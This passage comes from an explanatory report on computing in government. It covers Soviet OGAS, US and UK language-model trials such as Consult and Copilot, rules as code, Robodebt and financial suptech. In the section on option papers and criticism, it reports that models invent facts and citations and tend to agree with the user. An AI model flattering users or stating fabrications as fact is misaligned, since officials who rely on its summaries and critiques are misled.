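Viktor Glushkov, who ran a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a much larger system than Cybersyn for the Soviet Union, called the All-State Automated System, or OGAS in its Russian initials. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the state would still plan the economy without market prices, but computer models would make planning faster and smarter. Glushkov wanted a centre in Moscow, up to 200 more in other cities and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. He also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments.

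Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were absent. *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (Baraniuk, 2016) reports that the finance minister objected and was rumoured to have a private motive. The Politburo neither accepted nor rejected the plan.

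In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the media historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries. He says the capitalists behaved like socialists and the socialists like capitalists. The American state paid researchers to cooperate on a network, while Soviet institutions competed with one another and nobody could make them stop. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration both had reason to care who ran OGAS, since whoever did would see everyone else's figures. A review of the book on Danny Reviews highlights Peters's suggestion that Soviet administration suffered from too much flexibility, contrary to the usual picture of a rigid command system. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, also follows the proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies". The ministries ended up building their own computer systems, most of which couldn't exchange data.

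Peters's account explains why the Soviet Union never built OGAS, but it can't show whether OGAS would have worked. Factories already misreported their output to meet their targets, and they could have sent the same false figures over a faster network.

### How far the comparison goes

In all these projects, the people who built the tools had to decide in advance which numbers mattered, and whatever they left out had little influence on the result. A fire that drove a family out of the Bronx counted only as an alarm and some hours of work. The tools also changed who could see which information, which is why factory managers and Soviet ministries cared about them. Faster calculation didn't settle the arguments that held projects up, such as whether an agency should give up a programme or who should own the network.

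Language models remove some of the obstacles these systems faced. They can read letters, inspection reports and minutes, so nobody has to visit every plant to pick five variables. They also ease the shortage of analysts that worried Novick. An official can start using a chatbot without high-level approval such as a Politburo vote. Rival departments can still refuse to share their data, though, and no model can recover a figure that nobody collected. In the example of the training schemes, a language model could read every trainee's file and still be unable to determine who would have found work anyway.

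The older tools were easier to check than a language model is. The travel-time formula has a handful of symbols, and two outsiders with access to RAND's reports could work out what it ignored. A language model has no such formula, and the reasons it gives for its advice may not be the ones that produced it. Cybersyn also left people to find the remedy after each warning. An AI agent could apply a remedy itself, so a grace period like Beer's would matter more, and it would be just as easy to lose.

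Wildavsky's point about reversing mistakes applies to AI too. A ministry that takes advice from a chatbot can start ignoring it next week, but one that has dismissed its caseworkers and given their files to AI agents will find it much harder to go back.

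## What have governments done with language models since 2023?

Governments often blocked chatbots at first. In September 2023 the US Space Force told its staff to stop using web-based AI tools, partly because anything typed into a public chatbot goes to the company that runs it. The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia have since moved from bans to trials, and then to general assistants that thousands of officials use to summarise, draft and search. Government use of AI agents is mostly at an earlier stage, although the United Arab Emirates plans to give agents a large part of its government's work.

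### What the American figures count

A 2020 executive order requires US agencies to list their uses of AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, draws on three years of these lists. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Many are back-office tools, but more than half of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement.

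Five large agencies account for over half of the total. The average large agency listed 211 uses in 2025 and the average small one listed five. Among uses with a reported status, nearly 60% were at the pilot stage or earlier. Among systems with details of who built them, contractors helped build 72% of those fully deployed and about half of those still in preparation. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to put it into service.

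The lists are a poor guide to language models because they cover every kind of AI. Agencies compile them without much checking, and some have listed ordinary statistical languages such as R. The lists omit the work of the Department of Government Efficiency. The Pentagon doesn't have to submit a list, though it reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro.

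Agencies must say which of their AI uses are "high-impact" and how they manage the risks. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in service in 2025 lacked some of the required information. The label has also become narrower. Under President Biden it covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the Trump administration's version covers AI that forms "the principal basis" for one. Agencies downgraded 32 uses between the two years, including a tool that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Even within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency drops the label when AI isn't the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency has kept it for tools whose output is only one factor. A tool could go unlabeled because its formal role is only to advise, even if officials nearly always follow its advice.

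General-purpose assistants have spread alongside these specialised systems. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates one price for the whole government through its OneGov scheme, under which OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 in August 2025. That month the GSA also opened USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several companies. The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, for tasks such as drafting and summarising. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. That figure counts people with access, and does not measure how many use the tools or what they get from them.

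### Buying a chatbot or building one

Britain began by building its own tools. A government team called the Incubator for AI made a set named Humphrey. It includes Minute, which writes up meetings; Parlex, which searches parliamentary debates; and Redbox, the assistant for ministerial paperwork. Redbox had 5,330 users at its peak, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The team then stopped developing it because Microsoft and others had begun to put similar assistants into software that departments already paid for.

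Japan has kept its own language-model platform, called Gennai. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's technology, opened it to staff in May 2025. About 950 of the agency's roughly 1,200 employees used it in the first three months, and the agency planned to open it to more than 100,000 officials across the ministries in 2026. A government that runs its own platform can switch models without retraining staff, but it has to keep up with companies that spend far more.

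The Australian Government ran an early trial of a commercial product in the first half of 2024, giving about 7,600 staff access to Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. The *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* relied heavily on asking users what they thought, as did the British trials that followed.

### How Consult sorts replies

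The most closely tested Humphrey tool is Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 replies. Officials normally read a sample, draw up a list of common themes, and then read every reply and mark which themes it contains. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe how the software does this:

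1. A program looks for common themes in all the replies to a question. It produces a long list and condenses it into a short one.
2. Officials read both lists, with some example replies, and merge, split, add or rename themes.
3. A language model reads each reply and attaches one or more themes. It can also choose "Other" or "No Reason Given".
4. An official sees the reply beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices ticked, and corrects the ticks.
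5. The software counts how often each theme appears, so that policy staff can see which concerns were most common.

The first live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. At step 2, officials split a theme about people with legally protected characteristics into one theme for each characteristic, because they knew they would need to consider each group separately.

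The evaluators measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single reply it is

F1 = 2 × (themes both chose) / (themes Consult chose + themes the official chose).

Consult's choice of themes for the Scottish replies scored an average of 0.76 against the officials' final choices, and officials changed nothing in 60% of replies. The score falls when Consult misses a theme or picks a wrong one. For example, if Consult picks themes A and B and the official picks A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. In an earlier test, two people who sorted the same replies scored 0.81 against each other and agreed exactly 62% of the time, so Consult did nearly as well as a second person would. However, the Scottish officials started from boxes that Consult had already ticked, and automation bias may have raised its score.

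Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policymakers than exact counts, and that Consult's ranking was almost the same as the officials'. On average, a theme's rank differed by about one place or less. But in four of the six questions one theme's rank differed by four or five places, and in another question the top two themes were swapped. Consult found those two themes in 318 and 277 replies, whereas the officials found them in 250 and 329.

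Consult did worst at detecting missing themes. Officials used the "Other" label 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. When officials reviewed these replies, they often found that the original long list had covered them, so they had cut too many themes at step 2. That was partly a human mistake, but the language model didn't detect it either. A good objection that only one person raises may therefore be recorded as "No Reason Given".

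In a later, much larger test, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government reports that Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, compared with 0.74 between the groups. It also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This second comparison favours Consult because it could match either group's answer, while each group could match only the other's. The F1 scores are better evidence, and Consult's are still higher.

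After the Scottish test, the UK government said that officials would always review the themes and how Consult sorted replies into them. In Scotland, officials checked every reply, taking a median of 23 seconds each. At that speed, 50,000 replies would take about 320 hours, so the 22 hours spent on the water review probably covered only a sample, though the team also read submissions from interested organisations in full. Checking a sample may be sensible, and the Scottish officials themselves wanted to stop checking every reply once they trusted the sorting more. But the government's promise covers both checking every reply and checking a sample.

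The government projects that Consult will save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. The Scottish officials who used it said it saved them a lot of time sorting responses, though agreeing the themes was demanding and would be too slow to repeat for every consultation.

### The 26 minutes

In a trial from October to December 2024, twelve British government organisations gave Copilot licences to 20,000 people. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. This is Britain's best-known figure on AI in government, but it is based only on the 7,115 people who answered a survey near the end of the trial.

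The survey asked people to choose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and nobody timed any work. The analysts averaged the midpoints of these ranges, using 60 minutes as the highest value. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. The true average is probably between that and the analysts' figure, because people who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it.

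Usage records from one participant, the Department for Business and Trade, are another reason for caution about the 26-minute figure. Its licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach 26 minutes a day. The department's users estimated that Copilot saved them 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, on an email.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) took more care over what counts as a saving. The department asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and analysts studied 300 diaries covering 1,424 tasks. For each task, people estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. If they had thrown the result away, or had only done the task because Copilot was there, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. For example, if an official spends half an hour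 making a picture that would have taken two hours by hand, the simple saving is an hour and a half. If the official would never have made the picture without Copilot, it counts as half an hour lost. These corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Drafting documents did best, at 1.3 hours.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

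| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 13 | 42 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 11 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to settle anything, and some may have been better at Excel. Still, people reported in the diaries that they saved time on data analysis, while those observed using Copilot were slower and less accurate. Someone who has just used a tool has to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and can easily miss errors that a marker would find. In a survey, the slides would count as a success because they took seven minutes less.

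The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. Productivity "was not a key aim" and the evaluators collected little data on it, so the result doesn't show that Copilot failed. Some people spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. The department had given about 300 of its licences to staff picked at random. It could have compared their output with that of similar staff who weren't picked, but it measured satisfaction and self-reported time savings instead.

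A third evaluation added a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, then adjusted for differences such as age, grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is the strongest of the three British estimates, but managers and colleagues had nominated many of the licence holders, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and the savings were self-reported. The trial also left out Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public. The department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot nine months before the evaluation appeared in January 2026.

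### Evidence summaries, option papers and criticism

Policy analysis is the work that matters most for keeping pace with AI, and the trials show how officials use assistants for it. When someone asks Copilot a question about work, it searches the documents they are allowed to open, picks out passages that seem relevant and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. This works well for condensing a long report. Summarising research saved 0.8 hours per task in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, even after the corrections, and the observed users did it faster and more accurately than people working without Copilot.

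Language models also make things up. In the diary study, 22% of people said that Copilot had given them false or misleading information as fact, and another 11% weren't sure. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund Australia's employment department part of the fee for an A$440,000 report, after an academic noticed that the report cited studies that don't exist. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. Officials can catch this kind of error by looking up each reference, but that uses up some of the time saved.

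An option paper sets out several courses of action for a minister, with their costs and risks. Errors are harder to see in these papers, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the strongest objection to an option. Policy staff told the Government Digital Service that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that contained several conflicting opinions, which an option paper has to present fairly. Lawyers and policy staff in the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less useful than colleagues in human resources or communications did. One reason is that much of what makes an option workable, such as which minister will object, isn't written in any document that the software can search.

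Officials can also use a model for red-teaming, or attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. They might ask it to write an angry trade association's response, or to name the assumption most likely to fail. A false objection does little harm if the official can recognise it, so a model's tendency to invent things matters less here than in a summary. Missed objections matter more, because an official may take a short list of problems as a sign that the plan is sound. Models also tend to agree with the user, so officials often need to tell them directly to criticise. Red-teaming was not among the 15 named kinds of task in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries. The nearest was brainstorming, which saved about half an hour each time.

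Checking is uneven too. In 15% of the data analysis tasks, people either hadn't checked Copilot's work or said their checks weren't comparable with their usual ones. Data analysis was one of the two kinds of task on which the observed Copilot users scored lowest.

### A review that reports in 2027

All three British evaluations describe tools from late 2024 and early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since then. Newer accounts are mostly about institutions. *The Scaling State*, an October 2026 report from the London think tank Re:State, argues that the British state regularly publishes digital strategies but has struggled to turn them into results. In *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*, Hill (2026), also of Re:State, describes a civil service tired of reforms that promised too much, where the same ideas keep coming back but the changes never happen.

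Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, is now responsible for leading the adoption of AI in the civil service, which Romeo added to the job's published objectives in November 2026. Romeo is also leading a review of the civil service's "organisation, performance and transformation", which is expected to report its findings in early 2027, according to Civil Service World's *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings* (2026).

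Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November, argued that the civil service must look very different in future while keeping its values of impartiality, objectivity, honesty and integrity. Romeo recalled being given an office with six armchairs as a new official in 2000. Staff replaced them the next day with four chairs without arms, having realised that Romeo was one grade too junior. An AI assistant could have processed the furniture order faster, but the work would still have been a waste of time.

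The lecture also described the Carltona principle, from a 1943 court case, which treats a civil servant's decision as the minister's own. Romeo called it the core principle the civil service still operates under. It lets thousands of officials act in a minister's name without asking each time, while the minister remains answerable for what they do. The judges had human officials in mind, and it isn't obvious that the principle covers a decision that no official made.

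## Can law be written so that computers can apply it?

Tax offices, benefit agencies and payroll firms already apply a lot of law by computer, but each writes its own program from the same statute. Under rules as code, the government would write one official program while drafting the law and publish it beside the text for everyone's software to use. In *Cracking the Code*, a guide for the OECD, Mohun and Roberts (2020) expect that this would let agencies and firms apply a rule consistently and as soon as it became law, and let drafters test it on sample cases before it was final. Publishing a statute as a PDF isn't enough, because a computer can display the file but can't apply the rules in it.

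### A small benefit rule

Suppose that under a new statute a person aged 66 or over who lives alone and has an income below £200 a week receives a heating allowance of £30 a week. A programmer lists the inputs (age, income and living arrangements), writes conditions that test them, and sets the output, which is the amount to pay:

```
IF   age is 66 or more
AND  weekly income is less than £200
AND  another adult sleeps in the home on 3 nights a week or fewer
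THEN pay £30
ELSE pay £0
```

The first two conditions come straight from the statute, but the programmer had to invent the third. A computer can't apply "lives alone" until somebody decides what it means for a man whose daughter stays with him from Monday to Thursday. Under this program, it costs him £30 a week that she stays a fourth night. A caseworker might instead have asked whether the daughter had a home of her own.

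Without official code, each office that runs the scheme has to choose its own number of nights, and claimants may never learn what it is. If drafters wrote the program alongside the statute, they would notice early that the number was missing and could set it in the statute.

### From citizenship to family benefits

The best-known early attempt came from Imperial College London. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes writing most of the 1981 Act in Prolog, a programming language made up of logical rules. The Act's first clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent was a citizen or had settled there. In Prolog, this rule became the conclusion "x is a British citizen", followed by conditions about x's birth and parents.

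The software worked backwards from the conclusion. To find out whether Peter was a citizen, it looked for a rule that would make him one, then prompted the user to enter when and where Peter was born and who his parents were. The user could type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "how" to see the rules behind an answer.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without expert legal help. The work exposed gaps in the Act. For example, the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as a citizen's child unless somebody shows otherwise, but has no provision for cases where the parents are found later and don't qualify. Home Office officials who had worked on the Act saw a demonstration in 1984 and said that such a program could help with drafting.

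The translation also had to change as it grew. The team first wrote a rule for "x is a parent of y", then reached a section under which a child born before the parents married could become legitimate when they did. Whether someone counted as a parent now depended on the date, so the team had to revise every rule that mentioned parenthood. They tested the program on only a few real and imaginary people and never meant it for public use.

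Later projects concentrated on taxes and benefits, where the rules are mostly arithmetic and apply to millions of people. OpenFisca, an open-source platform that began in the French government in 2011, stores these rules as formulas that other software can use. Economists also use it to estimate the effects of reforms.

In New Zealand's Better Rules project, lawyers who draft legislation spent three weeks in 2018 working with policy staff, service designers and programmers to encode two existing laws, one on property tax rebates and one on holidays. They agreed on a diagram of the concepts and a decision tree, then used these to write both plain-English rules and code. Mohun and Roberts report that the team found it hard to encode laws that weren't designed for computers. The method led to a rebate calculator for people on low incomes and a tool that shows parents what financial help they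 can get. Still, in 2020 Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that used rules as code on a large scale.

Catala is a programming language designed for law. A programmer puts each piece of code beside the article it implements, so a lawyer can compare them. Statutes often give a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala lets the code follow the same pattern. *Catala* (2021) reports a translation of the whole French family benefits calculation, which rests on 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. The researchers compared it with OpenFisca, a program meant to follow the same law, and found a discrepancy.

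### Can a language model write the code?

Translating every existing statute into code by hand would take a long time, so researchers are testing whether language models can do it. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to turn 13 US state laws on data breaches into Python. Almost all the code compiled, and it scored well for correctness and for preserving the laws' structure and cross-references. The model did nearly as well on statutes not used to develop the method, though the researchers left other areas of law to future work.

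*Know Your Limits* (2026) tested code in a stricter logical form. Models had to translate legal problems into input for a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true. So much of the code failed to run that the researchers gave each model three chances to repair it using the error messages. Some models still produced invalid code, but all of Claude's was eventually valid, perhaps because Claude had seen more code of this kind in training.

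Better error messages help AI models correct the rules they draft. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one sentence of policy, and the researchers tested the rule on six cases the model hadn't seen. All five runs ended with a rule that passed every case, three on the first attempt and two after the model fixed a punctuation error. The researchers then tried two error messages on drafts with this kind of error. The first repair worked in 5 of 10 runs when the message only mentioned an expected semicolon, and in all 10 when it named the fix.

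Code that runs but gives the wrong answer is more dangerous than code that fails to run. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both kinds of mistake by a model from January 2024. In one case the model used a function that doesn't exist, so the program wouldn't run. In three others the code ran and looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. Wolfram Language's standard distance function shows how this can happen. It gives the distance between a point on the ground and a point 400 km directly above it as zero, so a rule about altitude that used it could run without an error message and still be useless.

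Testers can catch such errors by choosing cases where a right and a wrong program would give different answers. If a model wrote "£200 or less" instead of "less than £200" in the heating rule, nearly every claimant would get the correct payment. Only a test with an income of exactly £200 would reveal the mistake. Ordinary software is better than a model at finding some other faults. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a conventional checking program found every structural fault the researchers had planted. Models that reviewed sets of 64 rules noticed in only two or three sets out of ten that a rule could never apply.

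These tests used short texts or models that are now old, so they probably understate what current models can do. A better model would make fewer mistakes of the first kind and could also write many of the test cases. But it would still have to choose a number of nights to define "lives alone", and an official who received working code might not realise that the model had made that choice.

### AI and the rulebook in London and Abu Dhabi

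The British government has used AI to analyse its laws without turning them into code. In the conference talk *Rewiring the State*, Eoin Mulgrew (2026), who works in the data science team at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, said the Cabinet Office was about to pay outside lawyers £1.5 million to analyse the entire statute book. Instead, an engineer from the team spent a couple of weeks with the government's own lawyers and built them a tool to do it. New laws would have appeared faster than the outside firm could analyse them, so the government would have had to pay for the analysis again. The government's lawyers can rerun the tool whenever they like. Mulgrew gave no figures for the tool's accuracy, and the talk was partly a recruitment pitch.

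On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi's government announced a project with OpenAI called Machine-Readable Government. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a state news agency report carried by Gulf News, describes a system that puts selected regulations into a form AI can read and then helps officials check permit and certificate applications against them. Each assessment links to the rule it is based on, and officials make the final decision. The first pilot, on food imports, is already running.

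CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) reports that approvals that once took days could take minutes. The system could also help officials find conflicts between departments' rules and test changes before making them. The government doesn't intend the system to decide on its own in cases that materially affect people's rights or access to essential services. Construction permits, business licences and procurement are among the next planned uses. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) notes that the "AI-native" government is still a goal and that the project so far consists of a single pilot.

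The project resembles rules as code but may lack one of its main benefits. Publishing the machine-readable rules would let an importer check a shipment before sending it, but the state news agency's report doesn't mention this. The link to the governing rule helps an official see which clause the system relied on, but the official still has to judge whether the system interpreted that clause correctly.

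### Vague words, discretion and two versions of the law

Critics object that much of law is vague on purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles or roller skates, and no drafter could list every case in advance. Hart called this "open texture", a term that Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* traces to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Writing the rule as code would force someone to decide about roller skates at the start, instead of leaving the question to a judge with a real accident to consider.

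The Imperial College team had met this problem in the phrase "good character", which the Nationality Act doesn't define. Their program gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and left the question of his character to a person. The Act also lets a minister relax a time limit in special circumstances, so the team wrote one rule for ordinary cases and a second that applied only if the minister chose to use the power. Code can therefore leave room for human judgement and mark exactly where the law requires it. But an agency that wants to clear a backlog may be tempted to replace that judgement with a score.

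Mohun and Roberts make a similar defence. They think rules as code suits detailed rules that people apply over and over, and accept that a law against hate speech, for example, needs room for judgement. They also argue that digital services turn rules into precise instructions anyway, so it is better for the government to do this openly. This argument is convincing for a tax calculation but weaker for a law that officials apply case by case, because publishing code for it could make it more precise than it was before. Many rules about AI are of this kind, including Ofcom's demand for "robust" security on advertising accounts.

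It is harder to settle whether the text or the code should be binding when they differ. If the text is binding, the man whose daughter stays four nights can go to court and argue that he lives alone. If he wins, the government has to correct the code and work out who else is owed money, and everyone who copied the code has to update their software. If the code is binding, a programmer's mistake becomes law, and legislators have voted for rules most of them can't read. Mohun and Roberts list the legal status of coded rules, and how to find and correct errors in them, among the unresolved questions. Making the text binding seems safer, but few people will sue over £30 a week, so the code would still determine the outcome of nearly every case.

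### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm a wrong calculation can do. The welfare agency wanted to find people who had been overpaid because they had under-reported their earnings. By law, benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The agency often divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

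For example, someone might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefit for the other 13. Their yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person correctly received A$600 in each fortnight without work. The program uses the average income of A$1,000, calculates that the payment should have been A$200, and finds an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights. The person then gets a demand for A$5,200 that they don't owe.

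The agency then expected people to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In 2020 the government promised to repay about A$720 million. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as unfair and unlawful.

Defenders of rules as code can fairly reply that Robodebt was the opposite of what they propose. The formula did not implement the statute, and the agency did not publish it as an official version of the law for outsiders to test. Anyone running the example above on published code would have found the fault in minutes. A correct program would also have required each fortnight's income, and the agency would have had to admit that it didn't have those figures.

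Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Published code would have given claimants and their lawyers better evidence much sooner, but they would still have needed a court or a minister to stop the scheme.

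## What does financial supervision show about automated oversight?

Robodebt went wrong partly because the welfare agency didn't have the fortnightly income figures that the law required. Financial regulators have less of this problem because they can order banks and brokers to report in a fixed format. They have also searched those reports with software for decades and can punish firms that break the rules, so financial supervision is the best existing test of automated oversight.

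### From a report to a penalty

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and regularly runs stress tests, in which each bank estimates how much it would lose in a severe recession. *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025) describes the first steps of this process. A bank enters its figures through a web portal, where software checks their quality before the bank submits them. Another program then flags unusual values.

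A simple way to find outliers is to measure how far each figure is from the average. Suppose banks on average expect 4% of their mortgages to default, with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 0.5 points, and one bank reports 2%. That bank is four standard deviations below the average ((2 − 4) / 0.5 = −4), so a program that flags anything more than three away would raise an alert. The bank may have mistyped the number or played down its losses, or it may lend to safer customers. A supervisor compares the figure with the ECB's own models and with other banks' results, then follows up with the bank.

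If the weakness is real, enforcement begins. In 2025 the ECB required banks with poor risk data to set deadlines and interim milestones for fixing it. Where that failed, it used legally binding measures, which can include repeated fines until the bank complies.

Financial supervisors use software most in the early steps of oversight. In Central Banking's 2025 survey, *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, 21 of 33 authorities used suptech (supervisory technology). Of those 21, 20 used it to collect or check data and 17 used it for analysis.

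### Three systems at work

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to FINRA's *Technology*, it oversees more than 3,400 firms and runs hundreds of surveillance programs on up to 600 billion transactions a day. These programs look for practices such as spoofing. A trader who wants to sell at a high price places large buy orders, which makes demand look strong and pushes the price up. The trader then sells and cancels the buy orders.

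FINRA used to look for market manipulation with fixed rules that raised an alert when trading met a list of conditions. In FINRA's interview *Deep Learning* (2022), Susan Tibbs and C.K. Chow describe replacing 11 of these rules with eight neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. The team presented market data as charts in which a person could see the manipulation, and trained the networks to recognise it. Testing became harder because engineers could no longer check the rules by reading code, so FINRA had to work out new ways to test the models and monitor them in use. Staff still review everything the models flag and choose the new examples for retraining.

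Tibbs and Chow gave no false-alarm rate, though it largely determines how much work such a system creates. Suppose a model examines a million stretches of trading a day, of which 100 involve manipulation. If it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 honest ones, staff receive about 1,090 alerts a day, of which 8% are real. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 363 hours a day, or nearly 50 people. If the model wrongly flagged one in 10,000 instead, eight or nine people could do the work, and almost half the alerts would be real.

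The ECB's language tools save time on reading. When a bank appoints a board member, supervisors must decide whether the person is suitable. A program called Heimdall translates the bank's questionnaire into English and highlights possible problems. Hoppe credits it with helping to cut the average assessment from 109 days in 2023 to 97 in 2024. Some routine tasks have sped up far more. The ECB and national supervisors use over 100 software robots for them, some up to 15 times faster than people.

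Another ECB program, Athena, translates the documents that inspectors collect from a bank and answers questions about them, citing each source. Machado (2025), who sits on the ECB's supervisory board, says in *Artificial intelligence and supervision* that the main gain from such tools is better work, because supervisors can read more and link more sources. This is plausible, but Machado offers no measurements of the improvement, which is harder to measure than days saved.

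South Korea's financial regulator has a platform called ASAP that helps about 130 financial institutions detect phone scams, according to a 2026 S&P Global study of AI in supervision by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues. The institutions use federated learning, in which each one trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. A bank can therefore learn from a scam that hit another bank's customers without seeing their accounts. The study gives no figures for how many scams the platform catches or how many legitimate payments it flags.

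Fernández and colleagues do give staff-time figures for other tools. At Italy's market regulator, software that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. At an unnamed central bank, an AI agent that picks out risky areas at supervised firms cut the review from a week to less than a day.

### How far it has spread

The latest annual survey by the University of Cambridge's SupTech Lab found that 197 authorities in 140 countries had at least one live suptech tool, up from 54 authorities in 2022 (Wellington and Resch, 2025, *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*). The growth is real but hard to measure, because the survey has changed. The lab's *State of SupTech 2024 Exec Summary* (2024) used a narrower definition of suptech and counted 164 authorities. Only 148 authorities answered in 2025,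 so the 197 must include some that answered in earlier years (Lehtmets, 2025, *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*). The latest survey also found that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use suptech, compared with 53% in emerging and developing ones (CGAP, *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*).

Far fewer authorities depend on generative AI. Fernández and colleagues report that 2% of the 148 had it in sustained use, 16% had deployed it in a limited way and another 16% were running pilots. Among financial firms, 30% said they had fully deployed it. In *Starting with the basics*, a survey for the Bank for International Settlements, Prenio (2025) found that 12 of 42 authorities were using generative AI in supervision. They mostly used it to draft, summarise and translate, often with public tools such as ChatGPT. Staff at only one authority needed an AI tool to complete a supervisory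 process.

More recent surveys show faster growth, but the samples are small or the questions broader. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that 26 of 35 authorities used some form of AI in 2026, up from about a quarter a year earlier. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 48% of 130 regulators were at the exploring stage or not engaged with AI at all. Both findings can be true, since an authority where a few people summarise documents with a chatbot could count as using AI in one survey and as exploring it in the other.

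Staff may be slower to accept tools that make mistakes, and Prenio's respondents named inaccuracy and user acceptance as the two main obstacles. Amstad (2026), in *The Global State of SupTech*, describes a prototype from the Swiss regulator, FINMA, that reads a firm's documents before an inspection. To reduce errors, one model suggests passages worth a closer look, and another checks each suggestion against the text before an inspector sees it. This should cut false alarms, but it can't recover a passage that the first model missed.

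### What the software misses

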